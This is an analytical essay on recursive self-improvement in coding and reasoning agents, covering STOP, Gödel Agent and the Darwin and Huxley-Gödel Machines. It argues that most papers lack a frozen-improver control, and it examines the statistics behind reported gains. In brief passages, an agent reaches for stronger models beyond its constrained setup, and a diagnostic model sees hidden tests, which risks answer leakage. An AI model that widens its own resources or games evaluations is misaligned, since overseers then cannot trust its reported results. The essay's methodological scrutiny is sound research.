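STOP uses downstream performance as a stand-in for skill at self-editing. Zelikman and colleagues think the two plausibly go together, but warn that an improver that is better at optimizing task code "need not be better at optimizing itself".

GPT-3.5, for example, proposed an improver that replaces strings at random, with a small probability on each line. On a short parity program, this often changes nothing. An improver has more lines, so the same procedure is more likely to break it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each line has a 2% chance of damage, a 5-line program survives intact about 90% of the time and a 40-line program about 45%. The meta-utility tests the improver only on the short program, so its score barely reflects this risk.

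Scoring is also slower and noisier when the program being edited is an improver. Scoring a parity program takes only a quick run on some bit strings, while scoring a candidate improver requires calling a language model and then testing the output. A search strategy that needs many quick evaluations could therefore work well on parity and poorly in the next round of STOP.

In an appendix, Zelikman and colleagues define a utility that would reward self-editing directly. They write it for a maximizer `M`, a close relative of the improver that needs no starting program. Let `ũ(M)` be its average downstream score. For a chosen `λ` between 0 and 1, the new utility is

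- `u^λ(M) = ũ(M)` with probability `λ`
- `u^λ(M) = u^λ(M(u^λ))` with probability `1 − λ`

In the second case, `M` first produces a new maximizer, and the same random choice then applies to that one. The definition refers to itself but isn't circular, because the process eventually stops and returns a downstream score. With `λ = 1/2`, half of the weight goes to `M`'s own downstream performance, a quarter to its successor's, an eighth to the next successor's, and so on. The random string-replacer would lose much of its score here, since half of the evaluations would begin with it rewriting a maximizer.

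Zelikman and colleagues didn't run STOP with this utility, which they note takes more computation to evaluate. Using it would change what the loop selects for, so a run with it would still need a frozen arm to measure how much self-editing contributed.

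## Gödel Agent: a self-editing agent compared with a separate fixed designer

In STOP, a small outside program ran the rounds, and the improver only had to return new code. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent more control. A single running Python program contains the code that solves the tasks, the routine that edits this code and the logic that decides what to do next, and the agent can rewrite all of it. The paper appeared in 2025 at ACL, a computational-linguistics conference.

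The main experiment in the Gödel Agent paper compares Gödel Agent with Meta Agent Search, in which one fixed improver designs every agent. Gödel Agent scored higher on all four benchmarks. However, the two systems differ in many ways besides whether the improver can edit itself, and any of these differences could have produced the gap.

### One cycle

Yin and colleagues write `π` for the solver, which plays the part of the target agent, and `I` for the improver. In a system with a fixed designer, the solver changes according to

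`π_{t+1} = I(π_t, r_t)`

where `r_t` is the solver's current score. In Gödel Agent, both parts can change:

`π_{t+1}, I_{t+1} = I_t(π_t, I_t, r_t, g)`

Here `g` is a goal written in plain language. As in STOP, the improver edits text that includes itself.

The initial improver consists of a decision function, which asks GPT-4o what to do, and an action function, which does it. A typical cycle on the maths benchmark MGSM goes like this:

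1. The agent reads its own functions and variables from the program's memory, including the two functions that make up the improver.
2. It runs the solver on validation questions and gets back a score and examples of questions that went badly.
3. The decision function sends all this to GPT-4o, which returns a list of actions. In one analysis that Yin and colleagues print, the solver was at 45%. GPT-4o blamed missing reasoning steps, answers forced into whole numbers and confusion over problems in different languages, and it planned a second checking step and a translation step.
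4. The action function carries out the list. It might replace the solver's code and test the new version.
5. The last action calls the improvement routine again, and the next cycle begins.

The edits use monkey patching, or replacing a function while the program is running. Python looks up a function by name at each call, so after the name is pointed to new code, the next call runs that code. For example, if step 4 replaces the decision function, step 5 uses the replacement.

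"Recursive" has two meanings here. The improvement routine is recursive in the programming sense because it calls itself, and it would do so even if no edit ever changed it. Recursive self-improvement also requires that the routine change and that later edits be better as a result.

Gödel Agent has no archive and no fixed rule for keeping the best version. Yin and colleagues write on their project page for *Gödel Agent* (2025) that the system keeps improvements and rolls back regressions, but the algorithm in the paper contains no such step. The prompt only includes advice to backtrack when a bug persists, so the agent has to decide when to return to older code.

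### The scores against Meta Agent Search

The main comparison uses a constrained version of Gödel Agent, which can't access the internet or replace GPT-3.5 as the model that answers the questions. DROP scores are F1 and the rest are percent accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent, constrained | Gödel Agent, unconstrained |
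|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 65.8 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 | 80.9 ± 0.8 | 90.5 ± 1.8 |
| MGSM (maths) | 39.0 ± 3.4 | 53.4 ± 3.5 | 64.2 ± 3.4 | 90.6 ± 2.0 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 65.9 ± 3.2 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 70.9 ± 3.1 | 87.9 ± 2.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 31.6 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 | 34.9 ± 3.3 | 55.7 ± 3.1 |

The unconstrained scores are much higher, mainly because the agent started calling stronger models such as GPT-4o for help. The higher scores are therefore very weak evidence that its editing improved.

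Among the constrained results, only the 10.8-point lead on MGSM is clear. The leads on the other three benchmarks are 1.5 points or less, and the intervals overlap, though only slightly on DROP.

Even the MGSM intervals don't seem to include variation from one search to the next, which is an important source of chance. With 800 test questions and a score of 53.4%, the random choice of questions alone gives an interval of about ±3.5 points, which matches the table. Yin and colleagues ran six complete searches per benchmark, but it's unclear whether the table gives their average or the best of them.

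### What else differs between the two systems

Yin and colleagues copied the Meta Agent Search scores from the original paper instead of running the method again. They matched the benchmarks, the sizes of the question sets and the use of GPT-3.5 to answer, but much of the rest differs.

| | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model that writes the edits | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Starting point | archive of hand-designed agents | one chain-of-thought solver |
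| Feedback | overall scores, and errors when code fails | overall scores, errors and low-scoring examples |
| Help for the improver | two reviews of each design, up to five repairs | thinking step, error handling, code running, model calls |
| Stopping rule | after 30 iterations | up to 30 iterations, and the agent may stop earlier |
| Searches per benchmark | no number in the main text | 6 |
| Stated cost | $300 | about $15 |

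The models in the first row may be closer than they look, because "GPT-4" could cover several versions.

Feedback may well explain the maths result. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a numerical score "misses a lot of information" and suggest letting the improver read detailed logs of what went wrong. Gödel Agent gets some of this information. An improver that sees a wrong answer to a particular maths problem can fix the cause, rather than having to guess it from a score of "45%". Gödel Agent would keep this advantage even if it could never edit its improver.

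The starting points are also less different than they appear in the table. Gödel Agent begins with a single simple solver, but its prompt recommends techniques such as assigning roles to the model and LLM Debate, in which several copies of a model argue about an answer. Both are among the hand-designed agents in the comparison. Yin and colleagues describe the prompt as unrelated to the downstream tasks, which is fair in that it names no benchmark. But the prompt passes on human knowledge about how to build good solvers.

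The best MGSM solver printed in the Gödel Agent paper asks GPT-3.5 for five step-by-step solutions, tells it to verify each step and give a whole number, and returns the most common answer. This is close to self-consistency, a hand-designed method that also takes a vote over several solutions but scored only 28.2% in Hu and colleagues' tests. The wording of the prompt, the answer format and the code that queries the model probably account for much of the difference in score. The solver that scored 45% in the earlier example made just one model call, with an instruction to answer in whole numbers. If such details affect scores this much, results from two separately written systems are hard to compare.

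Gödel Agent cost one-twentieth as much as the fixed designer. Yin and colleagues attribute the lower cost to faster convergence, because feedback lets the agent adjust its direction. They may be right, but a frozen improver with the same feedback could adjust its direction too.

Let `F` be the MGSM score that Gödel Agent would reach with its improver frozen. The lead over Meta Agent Search then splits into two parts:

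`64.2 − 53.4 = (64.2 − F) + (F − 53.4)`

The first part comes from self-editing and the second from all the other differences. If `F` were 62, self-editing would have added 2.2 points and the other differences 8.6. Yin and colleagues did not measure `F`, so the 10.8-point lead is compatible with a large benefit from self-editing, no benefit, or a loss.

The Gödel Agent paper also compares the agent on MGSM with 30 independent random samples from GPT-4o, using the initial solver's prompts. The samples' accuracy stayed around 30%, while Gödel Agent's rose over its iterations. This is good evidence that the gains didn't come from luck across 30 samples. But independent samples can't build on earlier ones, whereas a frozen improver could still revise the latest solver after reading its mistakes.

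### Removing the initial tools

In their ablation, Yin and colleagues remove one of the four tools they gave the agent at the start. The thinking tool lets the agent write out an analysis before acting. Error handling stops a failed sequence of actions and passes the error message to the next step. Of the other two tools, one runs Python or command-line code and the other sends questions to a language model.

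| Initial tools | MGSM accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 64.2% | |
| Without thinking | 50.8% | −13.4 |
| Without error handling | 49.4% | −14.8 |
| Without code running | 57.1% | −7.1 |
| Without model calls | 60.4% | −3.8 |

The human-written tools matter. Removing either the thinking tool or error handling drops Gödel Agent below the 53.4% scored by Meta Agent Search, the fixed designer. Yin and colleagues consider the losses from removing code running and model calls minimal, and explain that the agent can build these functions itself. That seems reasonable for model calls, but removing code running lowers the score about half as much as removing the thinking tool. The ablation has no error bars, so the smaller differences could partly be chance.

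The agent could edit its improvement routine in all five arms of the ablation, so the ablation only compares self-editing agents that start with different tools. It supports the claim that GPT-4o writes better edits when it analyses failures first. That is narrower than the claim on the project page, where Yin and colleagues say the ablation confirms that self-reflection is critical to effective self-improvement.

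If a frozen version of Gödel Agent also scored 64% with all four tools and 49% without error handling, the drop in the ablation would have nothing to do with recursion. Any program that writes code by trial and error benefits from seeing its error messages.

The same page describes the process as "compounding". An ablation with one final score per arm can't test that claim, and neither can a rising accuracy curve, since Meta Agent Search produced one too.

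### How often the edits went wrong

Yin and colleagues ran 100 further trials on MGSM, each starting from chain-of-thought. Performance dropped temporarily in 92 of them. Fourteen ended with a worse solver than the initial one, and four terminated by accident.

The accidental terminations are the most relevant to self-reference, because they typically happened when the agent damaged its own improvement routine and could no longer continue. Freezing that routine should almost eliminate such failures. Temporary performance drops are less relevant, because a frozen improver can also write a bad solver.

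These failures also affect how to read the main results. With a 14% failure rate, six independent searches would include at least one failure about 60% of the time (1 − 0.86⁶), so the average over six searches could be quite different from the best of the six. *POLARIS*, a later Gödel agent for small language models, is more cautious, using small code patches and conservative checks.

### Did the improver itself get better?

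The clearest evidence that Gödel Agent edits its improver comes from the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In several runs, the agent added more detailed error tracing to its improver. It also improved the logs, removed redundant code and allowed parts of the optimization to run in parallel.

These are real changes to the improver, and better error tracing could plausibly lead to better edits, but Yin and colleagues don't measure how much the changes helped. The largest gains they identify came from changes to the solver. Checking answers with code added over 10 percentage points, and retrying the task with data from earlier attempts added over 15.

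In another run, the agent failed six times to improve the solver, then replaced the language model with a search program that tries combinations of numbers and operations. This raised accuracy to 100%. The original improver might have made the same edit, since GPT-4o could surely already identify brute force as a way to solve the Game of 24. With accuracy already at its maximum, even a much better improver couldn't have shown any further benefit.

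### The missing arm

The control would run Gödel Agent again but bar it from editing its improvement routine:

`π_{t+1} = I_0(π_t, I_0, r_t, g)`

The agent could still read the routine, see the low-scoring questions and rewrite the solver, with all other conditions the same. Zhang and colleagues later ran a control of this kind with hyperagents.

Freezing the routine in Gödel Agent takes care because the solver and the improver share code. The printed MGSM solver, for example, queries GPT-3.5 through a helper function that the agent can also use to get advice on its edits. If the agent improved this function to help the solver, it would improve its own editing too. The control should therefore give the improver a private copy of the original helper functions and restore that copy before each cycle. An instruction in the prompt wouldn't be enough, since GPT-4o might ignore it.

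The agent's record of earlier attempts should keep growing in both arms. Otherwise, the control would remove memory as well as self-editing, and the loss of either could explain a lower score.

Cost was probably not much of an obstacle. At about $15 per search, six frozen searches on MGSM would have cost roughly $90, and running 100 to match all the trials would have cost about $1,500.

Yin and colleagues could use the same control to test their explanation for why losing some tools does little harm, by removing the code-running tool from both the self-editing and the frozen agent. If the self-editing agent recovers by building a replacement into its improver, the frozen agent's performance should drop more. A similar drop in both would suggest that self-editing did little to replace the tool.

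## The Darwin Gödel Machine with its improver frozen

Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on two coding benchmarks against a frozen version, in which the original improver made every edit, a control that neither STOP nor Gödel Agent came with. The self-editing system finished 11 percentage points ahead of the frozen one on SWE-bench and 10 points ahead on Polyglot.

This is a much better test than comparing Gödel Agent with another system, because almost everything except the editor stays the same. However, there is only one reported control run per benchmark, and the test's scope is limited because a separate fixed model decides what to change in both runs.

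### One iteration

The seed is a language model with two tools: a Bash shell for running commands and a simple file editor. Each run then creates 80 new agents, one per iteration. The outer loop draws a parent at random from the archive, giving each agent the weight

`w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)`

Here `α` is the share of tasks the agent solves, and `n` is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor is about 0.05 for an agent at 20%, 0.27 at 40% and 0.5 at 50%, so strong agents get most of the draws. The second factor shifts some draws to agents with few working children. An agent at 50% with ten working children has a weight of 0.045, about the same as an agent at 20% with none. Broken children don't count towards `n`, so failed edits don't lower a parent's weight.

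OpenAI's o1 then examines a task that the parent failed, using a prompt template that never changes. o1 receives the parent's code, a log of the attempt, the patch (the set of code changes) that the parent submitted, and the hidden tests with their results. It lists possible improvements to the agent, picks one, and writes it up as a GitHub issue, which programmers use to report bugs and request features. An issue might ask for a way to view part of a file.

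Showing o1 the hidden tests could let answers leak into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this. In any case, the same leak could have happened in the frozen run.

The parent now works on the issue as an ordinary programming task, except that it edits a copy of its own code. During this step the parent runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a 2024 Anthropic model, whichever benchmark the run uses.

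Finally, the child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two attempts another 140. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of 60 SWE-bench tasks at $350, which explains why they score only the best agents thoroughly. Polyglot scores are based on 50 tasks. Children that can edit code enter the archive, however badly they do on the tasks.

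### The one step that changes hands

The paper's Algorithm 1 and Algorithm 2 differ only in which agent carries out the `modify` call. That call covers two steps, and only the second differs between the runs:

| Step inside `modify` | Algorithm 1, self-editing | Algorithm 2, frozen improver |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | `issue = o1(p, failed task)` | `issue = o1(p, failed task)` |
| Implement | `child = p.solve(issue, code of p)` | `child = g_0.solve(issue, code of p)` |

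So the control only tests how well agents implement a written request. According to the appendix, o1 analyses each parent's logs and proposes the next feature, although the paper's main text describes the parent as doing this itself.

Deciding what to build is arguably the harder half of improving an agent, and no part of this system gets better at it. Humans also wrote a good deal of advice into o1's prompt, recommending tools that work on any repository, warning against workflows that force the agent to use a particular tool, and banning endless loops. o1 gets this advice at every iteration of both runs.

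If the agents did their own diagnosis, the gap between the runs could widen or narrow. Evolved agents might learn to choose better changes, or they might choose worse ones than o1, which Zhang and colleagues picked because it reasoned better than the other models available at the time. The researchers see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agents take over the diagnosis, but they didn't test it.

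The diagnosis step can probably be improved. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) notes that self-editing systems have based each edit on one agent's attempt at one task, typically a recent failure. An agent may fail a task for reasons mostly unrelated to its general weaknesses, and the editor can't tell from a single log which failures recur. The Mendel system can also show the editor an agent's attempts at several tasks, or a different agent's attempt at the same task. According to the paper, these comparisons led to reusable improvements to the agents' workflow. A frozen improver could benefit from such comparisons too, as it could from the extra feedback in Gödel Agent.

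### Four arms out of six

Besides the full system and the frozen improver, Zhang and colleagues ran two variants that still edit themselves but choose parents differently. The table arranges all four by parent choice and editor. Each cell lists the SWE-bench score, then the Polyglot score. The seed scored 20.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on Polyglot.

| Parent choice | Improver edits itself | Improver frozen |
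|---|---|---|
| Weighted draw from the archive | 50.0% / 38.0% | 39.0% / 28.0% |
| Always the best agent so far | 39.7% / 30.0% | not run |
| Always the newest working agent, no archive | 23.0% / 14.0% | not run |

Freezing the improver lowers the score by 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. Always choosing the best agent lowers the scores by about the same amount, 10.3 and 8 points, since the 2-point difference on Polyglot is a single task. Removing the archive lowers them by 27 and 24 points, which brings the Polyglot score back to that of the seed.

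Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-improvement and the archive are both essential for sustained gains. Sakana AI, which took part in the project, writes in its blog post *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the control "performs far worse". But the control still achieved 19 points of the full system's 30-point gain on SWE-bench and 14 points of its 24-point gain on Polyglot. It also did about as well as a self-editing system that chose parents greedily, so self-reference helped here about as much as a sensible hand-written rule for choosing parents.

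The greedy arm stands in for the earlier system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), in which the best agent so far made each edit. Over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000, the agents' score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53%. Robeyns et al. hoped that agents that were better at coding would also be better at editing themselves, so that the gains would compound. But they report no frozen arm, so we can't tell how much of the 36-point gain a fixed editor would have achieved.

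The greedy arm is only a loose stand-in for the system that Robeyns and colleagues built. In their system, the editing agent reads the archive and decides what to improve, while in the greedy arm o1 still decides. The two also define the "best" agent differently. Robeyns and colleagues rank agents by a utility that gives half its weight to the benchmark score and a quarter each to low cost and speed. The 39.7% is therefore evidence about greedy parent choice inside the Darwin Gödel Machine, not an estimate of how their system would have done.

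Of the empty cells, a frozen improver with no archive would be the most useful to fill. In the no-archive arm, a bad edit does damage twice, because the damaged agent is both the starting point for the next edit and the program that has to make it. A frozen improver would still start from the damaged agent, but it would not be damaged itself. If the frozen improver reached 30% on SWE-bench without an archive (an invented figure), self-editing would lower the score by 7 points without an archive and raise it by 11 with one, and the archive would mainly protect the improver from its own bad edits.

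Without that arm, the 11 points estimate the value of self-reference only in a system that can go back to older agents.

### How much of the gap could be chance

On Polyglot, the best self-edited agent solved 19 of 50 tasks and the best agent from the control solved 14. If we treat each task as an independent draw, the standard error of the difference is

`√(0.38 × 0.62 / 50 + 0.28 × 0.72 / 50) ≈ 0.094`

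or a little over 9 points. The 10-point gap is therefore about one standard error. Two equally good agents would differ by that much more than a quarter of the time.

SWE-bench gives a clearer result if both scores come from 200 tasks. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many tasks they used for the control, but the percentages suggest 200. The control's 39.0% is 78 out of 200, and no score on 60 tasks rounds to it (23 correct would be 38.3% and 24 would be 40.0%). The no-archive arm's 23.0% is 46 out of 200 and can't come from 60 tasks either, although an agent with that score should not have qualified for the larger set. Zhang and colleagues probably scored the final agent from each arm on all 200 tasks, regardless of its score on the first 60.

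On that assumption, the standard error is about 5 points, so the 11-point gap is a little over two standard errors. Equally good agents would differ by at least that much about one time in forty. If the control's score instead came from about 60 tasks, say 23 out of 59, the standard error would be about 7 points and the result would look much less secure.

Both arms faced the same tasks, so researchers can compare them by counting only the tasks that one agent solved and the other failed. This usually gives a smaller margin of error. Zhang and colleagues have published the model logs from their experiments, so other researchers could probably make this comparison without rerunning anything.

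The result may also not hold for other kinds of code, because about three-quarters of the 200 SWE-bench tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems in training, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it "Flawed". These problems affect both arms, so they don't obviously favour self-editing.

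#### Picking the winner inflates its score

Each score in the table belongs to the best agent of its run, and which agent scores best depends partly on luck. Zhang and colleagues retested the seed and the best self-edited agent on the full Polyglot benchmark. The seed's score barely changed, from 14.0% to 14.2%, but the best agent's fell from 38.0% to 30.7%, probably because the search had selected it for doing well on the 50 tasks used in the first test.

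The paper reports no such retest for the control's best agent. That agent's 28.0% score comes from the same kind of selection, so it would probably fall too, but we don't know by how much. At the paper's estimate of $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks, the retest would have been very cheap.

The full system also had more chances to get a high score by luck. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of its children (41 of 80) could still edit code, against 32.5% (26 of 80) in the control. If all these agents were equally good and differed only through noise in their scores, the best of 41 would score about 2.17 standard errors above the true level on average, and the best of 26 about 1.98. For an agent that solves around 40% of 60 tasks, one standard error is 6.3 points, so the extra draws would explain only `0.19 × 6.3`, or about 1 point, of the 11-point gap.

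#### Three repeats of one arm

The calculations so far treat each final agent as fixed. A second search would produce a different agent, and measuring this separate source of random variation requires repeated runs.

Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and got a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Scores of 38%, 42% and 42% would match those figures. The run in their main table may have been the worst of the three, which would mean the table understates the full system's average score.

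If the control varied as little as the full system, its 28.0% would be more than five standard deviations below that mean, and chance would be a poor explanation. But the paper reports no repeat of the control, and a frozen search might vary more. Even the full system's spread is uncertain, because it is estimated from only three runs. Assuming roughly normal scores, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 1.2 to 14.5 points.

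The spread of 2.3 points is compatible with the standard error of 9 because the two measure different things. All three runs used the same 50 tasks, so their spread indicates how much results vary between searches on those tasks. The standard error also includes variation due to which 50 tasks were picked. On this evidence, the gap is probably real on these tasks but much less certain on others.

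SWE-bench has no repeats at all, for an understandable reason: one run of the full system took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

### Why an edited editor might break fewer agents

The shares of working children come closer to measuring the improver than the final scores do, because they count how often an edit produces an agent that can still edit. The shares differ by 18.8 percentage points, with a standard error of nearly 8. The true uncertainty is larger, since siblings inherit the same faults from their parent.

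A likely explanation, which Zhang and colleagues don't test, is the seed's file editor. To change a single line, the model has to write out the whole file again. If it makes a harmful error in one of every thousand lines it writes, it would reproduce a 400-line file correctly about 67% of the time. With an editor that replaces only a ten-line passage, it would avoid harmful errors 99% of the time.

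The seed isn't completely stuck with this, because it also has Bash and can change single lines with standard commands. How often it did so isn't clear from the paper. Still, the self-editing run found better tools. The changes that led to its best SWE-bench agent include, in this order:

1. a check that rejects empty patches and patches that only touch test files, followed by another attempt
2. an option to view selected lines of a file
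3. a command that replaces one exact passage of text
4. a summary of the conversation when it gets too long for the model
5. up to three candidate patches per problem, with tests to choose between them
6. a record of earlier patches and their test results, for use in later attempts

In the full system, each of these changes can help the agent edit its successor as well as solve benchmark tasks. In the control, the same changes may appear in the target agents, but the seed keeps editing with its original tools. Changes 2 and 3 seem especially useful for editing an agent's own code. Changes 1 and 5 work partly by giving the editor more attempts, much like the extra batches in STOP's evolved improver.

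The no-archive arm complicates this explanation. Its agents also edit themselves, but only 32.5% of their children worked, the same share as in the control, so self-editing alone is not enough to raise the share. The explanation could still be right if the no-archive agents never acquired better editing tools or lost them again, which is plausible because their final score was close to the seed's. But it is also possible that some agents are easier to modify without breaking them, and that only the full system found and kept such agents.

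The share of child agents that work is a crude measure, because an editor that only added a harmless comment each time would score 100% without improving anything. The Huxley-Gödel Machine was built around the separate question of whether an agent's coding score predicts how well it improves other agents.

If it kept producing working children at a rate of 32.5%, the frozen seed would need about 126 iterations to reach 41. The two arms ran for the same number of iterations, but the control cost about $10,000 and the full system about $22,000. Part of the difference is the cost of scoring 15 more working agents, at $350 or more each, and Zhang and colleagues note that better agents tend to be more expensive to run. On the full system's budget, the control could have run for perhaps 175 iterations.

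The Darwin Gödel Machine paper defends the extra cost by arguing that a system that keeps improving is preferable to a cheaper one that stagnates, and reports that the control's gains tapered off quickly. The control may have stalled, but a flat stretch in a single run is weak evidence of that. Even if every new agent were a random draw from the same unchanging pool, the hundredth would have only a 1% chance of beating all the others. Records get rarer in any search of this kind, so the control could still have been improving slowly. Running it until it had spent $22,000 would have been a fairer test.

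### On Polyglot, the editor uses a different model

SWE-bench is a better test of self-reference than Polyglot. In the SWE-bench run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet both solves the tasks and edits the scaffold. In the Polyglot run, Claude still edits the scaffold, but OpenAI's o3-mini solves the tasks. Selection on Polyglot therefore favors scaffolds that help o3-mini, even if they don't help Claude.

Zhang and colleagues ran a test that bears on this, though for another purpose. They took the best agent from the Polyglot run, replaced o3-mini with other models, and compared it with the seed on the full benchmark.

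| Model solving Polyglot tasks | Seed | Best agent from the Polyglot run |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, used in the search | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), used for the edits | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

They read this as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models. But the gain falls from 16.5 points with o3-mini to 1.3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with its successor. Much of what the search found seems to have been ways to get o3-mini to work properly inside the scaffold.

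This makes the Polyglot control harder to interpret. If better coding agents are also better editors, as the paper assumes, the relevant score is the one with Claude, since Claude does the editing. The evolved agent's score with Claude is barely higher than the seed's, so it would be odd if using it as the editor added 10 points to the final result.

There are several possible explanations. Editing an agent's code means working in a Python repository with several files, which is closer to SWE-bench than to Polyglot's short exercises. On SWE-bench, the same Polyglot agent scored 24.5%, compared with the seed's 20.0%, so it may have improved somewhat at this kind of work. Some of its ancestors may also have been better editors than the winning agent, or the benchmark score may be a poor measure of editing skill. Finally, much of the 10-point gap may have been luck, since the standard error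 is 9 points.

SWE-bench doesn't have this problem. The best agent from that run also did far better than the seed with other models, scoring 59.5% against 19.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33.0% against 23.0% with o3-mini. Nobody reports how the control's best agent does with a newer model, so these comparisons show that the search as a whole found something useful, but they don't show how much self-editing contributed.

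### One good tool would be enough

Suppose the SWE-bench gap is real and comes from better editing. It could still be a one-off gain.

In a hypothetical run, 32.5% of children work for the first 25 iterations, as in the control. Then an agent acquires the command for replacing a passage of text, and the share jumps to 60% for the other 55 iterations. The run would produce `0.325 × 25 + 0.6 × 55`, or about 41 working children, the same number as the full system. The improver improves only once in this example, but a run in which each editor was slightly better than the one before could give the same total, so we can't distinguish the two from the overall share.

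The seed's basic tools make the one-off reading more plausible. Robeyns and colleagues also gave their first agent an editor that could only overwrite whole files, and it quickly wrote itself one that makes partial changes. Since both systems found the same fix for the same handicap, some of the benefit of self-editing may come just from removing that handicap, which a programmer could have done in an afternoon.

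An extra arm could test this by giving the frozen seed a command for replacing text and the option to view selected lines whenever it acts as improver. The agents it edits would still start from the original seed, so they would begin at the same level as in the other arms. If this arm finished near 50% on SWE-bench, the two better tools would account for most of the gap. If it stayed near 39%, the edited improvers must have gained something else.

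The logs may already contain part of the answer. Researchers could divide the 80 iterations into four blocks of 20 and compare the share of working children in each. If the share jumped once and then levelled off, that would suggest a one-off gain, while a steady rise would be a first sign of more than that. With 20 edits per block, each share would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a single run would reveal only a large change. The three Polyglot repeats would help if their logs are available too.

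## The Huxley-Gödel Machine: whether a good coding agent is also a good improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high coding scores, on the assumption that better coders are also better editors. If that assumption is wrong, the outer loop often picks the wrong agents to do the editing, and a comparison with a frozen improver will understate what self-editing could add.

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one behind MetaSkill-Evolve) tested the assumption by comparing agents' coding scores with how well their descendants later did. They found only a weak relationship, which they call the Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch, and built a search that picks parents by their descendants' results rather than their own scores.

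### Scoring an agent by its descendants

In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, a notion that Wang and colleagues take from the biologist Julian Huxley. They define an agent's clade metaproductivity, or CMP, as the score they expect from the best member of its clade when the search ends:

`CMP(a) = E[max U(a')]`, over all `a'` in the final clade of `a`

Here `U` is the share of tasks an agent solves, and `E` is the average over the ways the search might go. CMP therefore depends on the outer loop and the remaining budget as well as on the agent.

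Nobody can observe this value during a search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling every test result in the clade so far:

`estimate(a) = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade)`

Suppose a seed has two children, A and B, and each agent below has attempted 20 tasks (the numbers are invented).

| Agent | Parent | Own score | Clade estimate | Best descendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
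| A | seed | 12/20 = 60% | 24/60 = 40% | 30% |
| A1 | A | 6/20 = 30% | 30% | none |
| A2 | A | 6/20 = 30% | 30% | none |
| B | seed | 8/20 = 40% | 29/60 = 48% | 55% |
| B1 | B | 10/20 = 50% | 21/40 = 52.5% | 55% |
| B2 | B1 | 11/20 = 55% | 55% | none |

A rule that always edits the best scorer would edit A again, even though both of A's children scored far worse than A. The clade estimates favour B's branch, where each generation scored higher than the one before.

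The estimate is an average across the clade, while CMP depends on the clade's best agent. The search narrows this gap by giving more tests to agents that are doing well, which increases their weight in the average. If B2 attempted 40 more tasks and again solved 55% of them, B's estimate would rise from 48% to 51%.

To choose a parent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near its clade estimate, and edits the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when the clade has few test results, so a little-tested branch still has a chance of being chosen. The distribution narrows as results accumulate and as the budget runs out.

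Wang and colleagues also prove that perfect knowledge of CMP is enough to reproduce Schmidhuber's Gödel machine in a simplified setting. In that setting, only the final agent's score matters, each edit uses one unit of budget, proofs use none, and the machine can only accept or reject the latest child. Once it accepts an agent, every agent it can still reach descends from that one, so CMP is exactly the value it needs to compare. The theorem explains why CMP is a sensible target, but it doesn't show how closely a pooled average approximates it.

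### How well each signal predicted the descendants

For each agent in a finished search, Wang and colleagues took the best score among its descendants, excluding the agent itself, and measured how that score correlated with the signal each method uses to pick parents. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and Robeyns and colleagues' Self-Improving Coding Agent, the signal was the agent's own score.

The clade estimate would have an unfair advantage here because it includes the best descendant's results. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the agent's own results and the whole branch containing the best descendant, then calculated the estimate from the rest. The weighted correlations below give more weight to agents whose signal is based on more tests.

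| Method | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

Squaring the weighted correlations gives the share of variation that a linear relationship accounts for. An agent's own score accounts for roughly 8 to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score, and the clade estimate accounts for 39 to 61%. The clade estimate's advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller without weighting, with a correlation of 0.512 against 0.444 for the agent's own score.

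These figures come from different searches, so they don't compare the signals directly. The first two methods use the same signal, so the large gap between their correlations (0.285 and 0.444) must come from differences between the searches. A fairer comparison would calculate both signals for the same agents in one search tree.

The adjustment to the clade estimate also leaves some agents without a value. In the example, B has only one child, so removing that child's branch leaves nothing. Such agents presumably dropped out of the calculation, so the clade estimate may have been tested on an easier set of agents, those with several children. The number of agents behind each correlation isn't given, and the agents aren't independent because some share a best descendant, as B and B1 share B2.

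Noise in the scores could also explain part of the mismatch. Suppose the agents' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the testing noise does too. Even if true scores predicted the descendants' performance perfectly, the expected measured correlation would be at most about 0.71 (the square root of one half), and noise in the descendants' scores would lower it further. The clade estimate pools many tests, which reduces the noise, so it could predict better for that reason alone.

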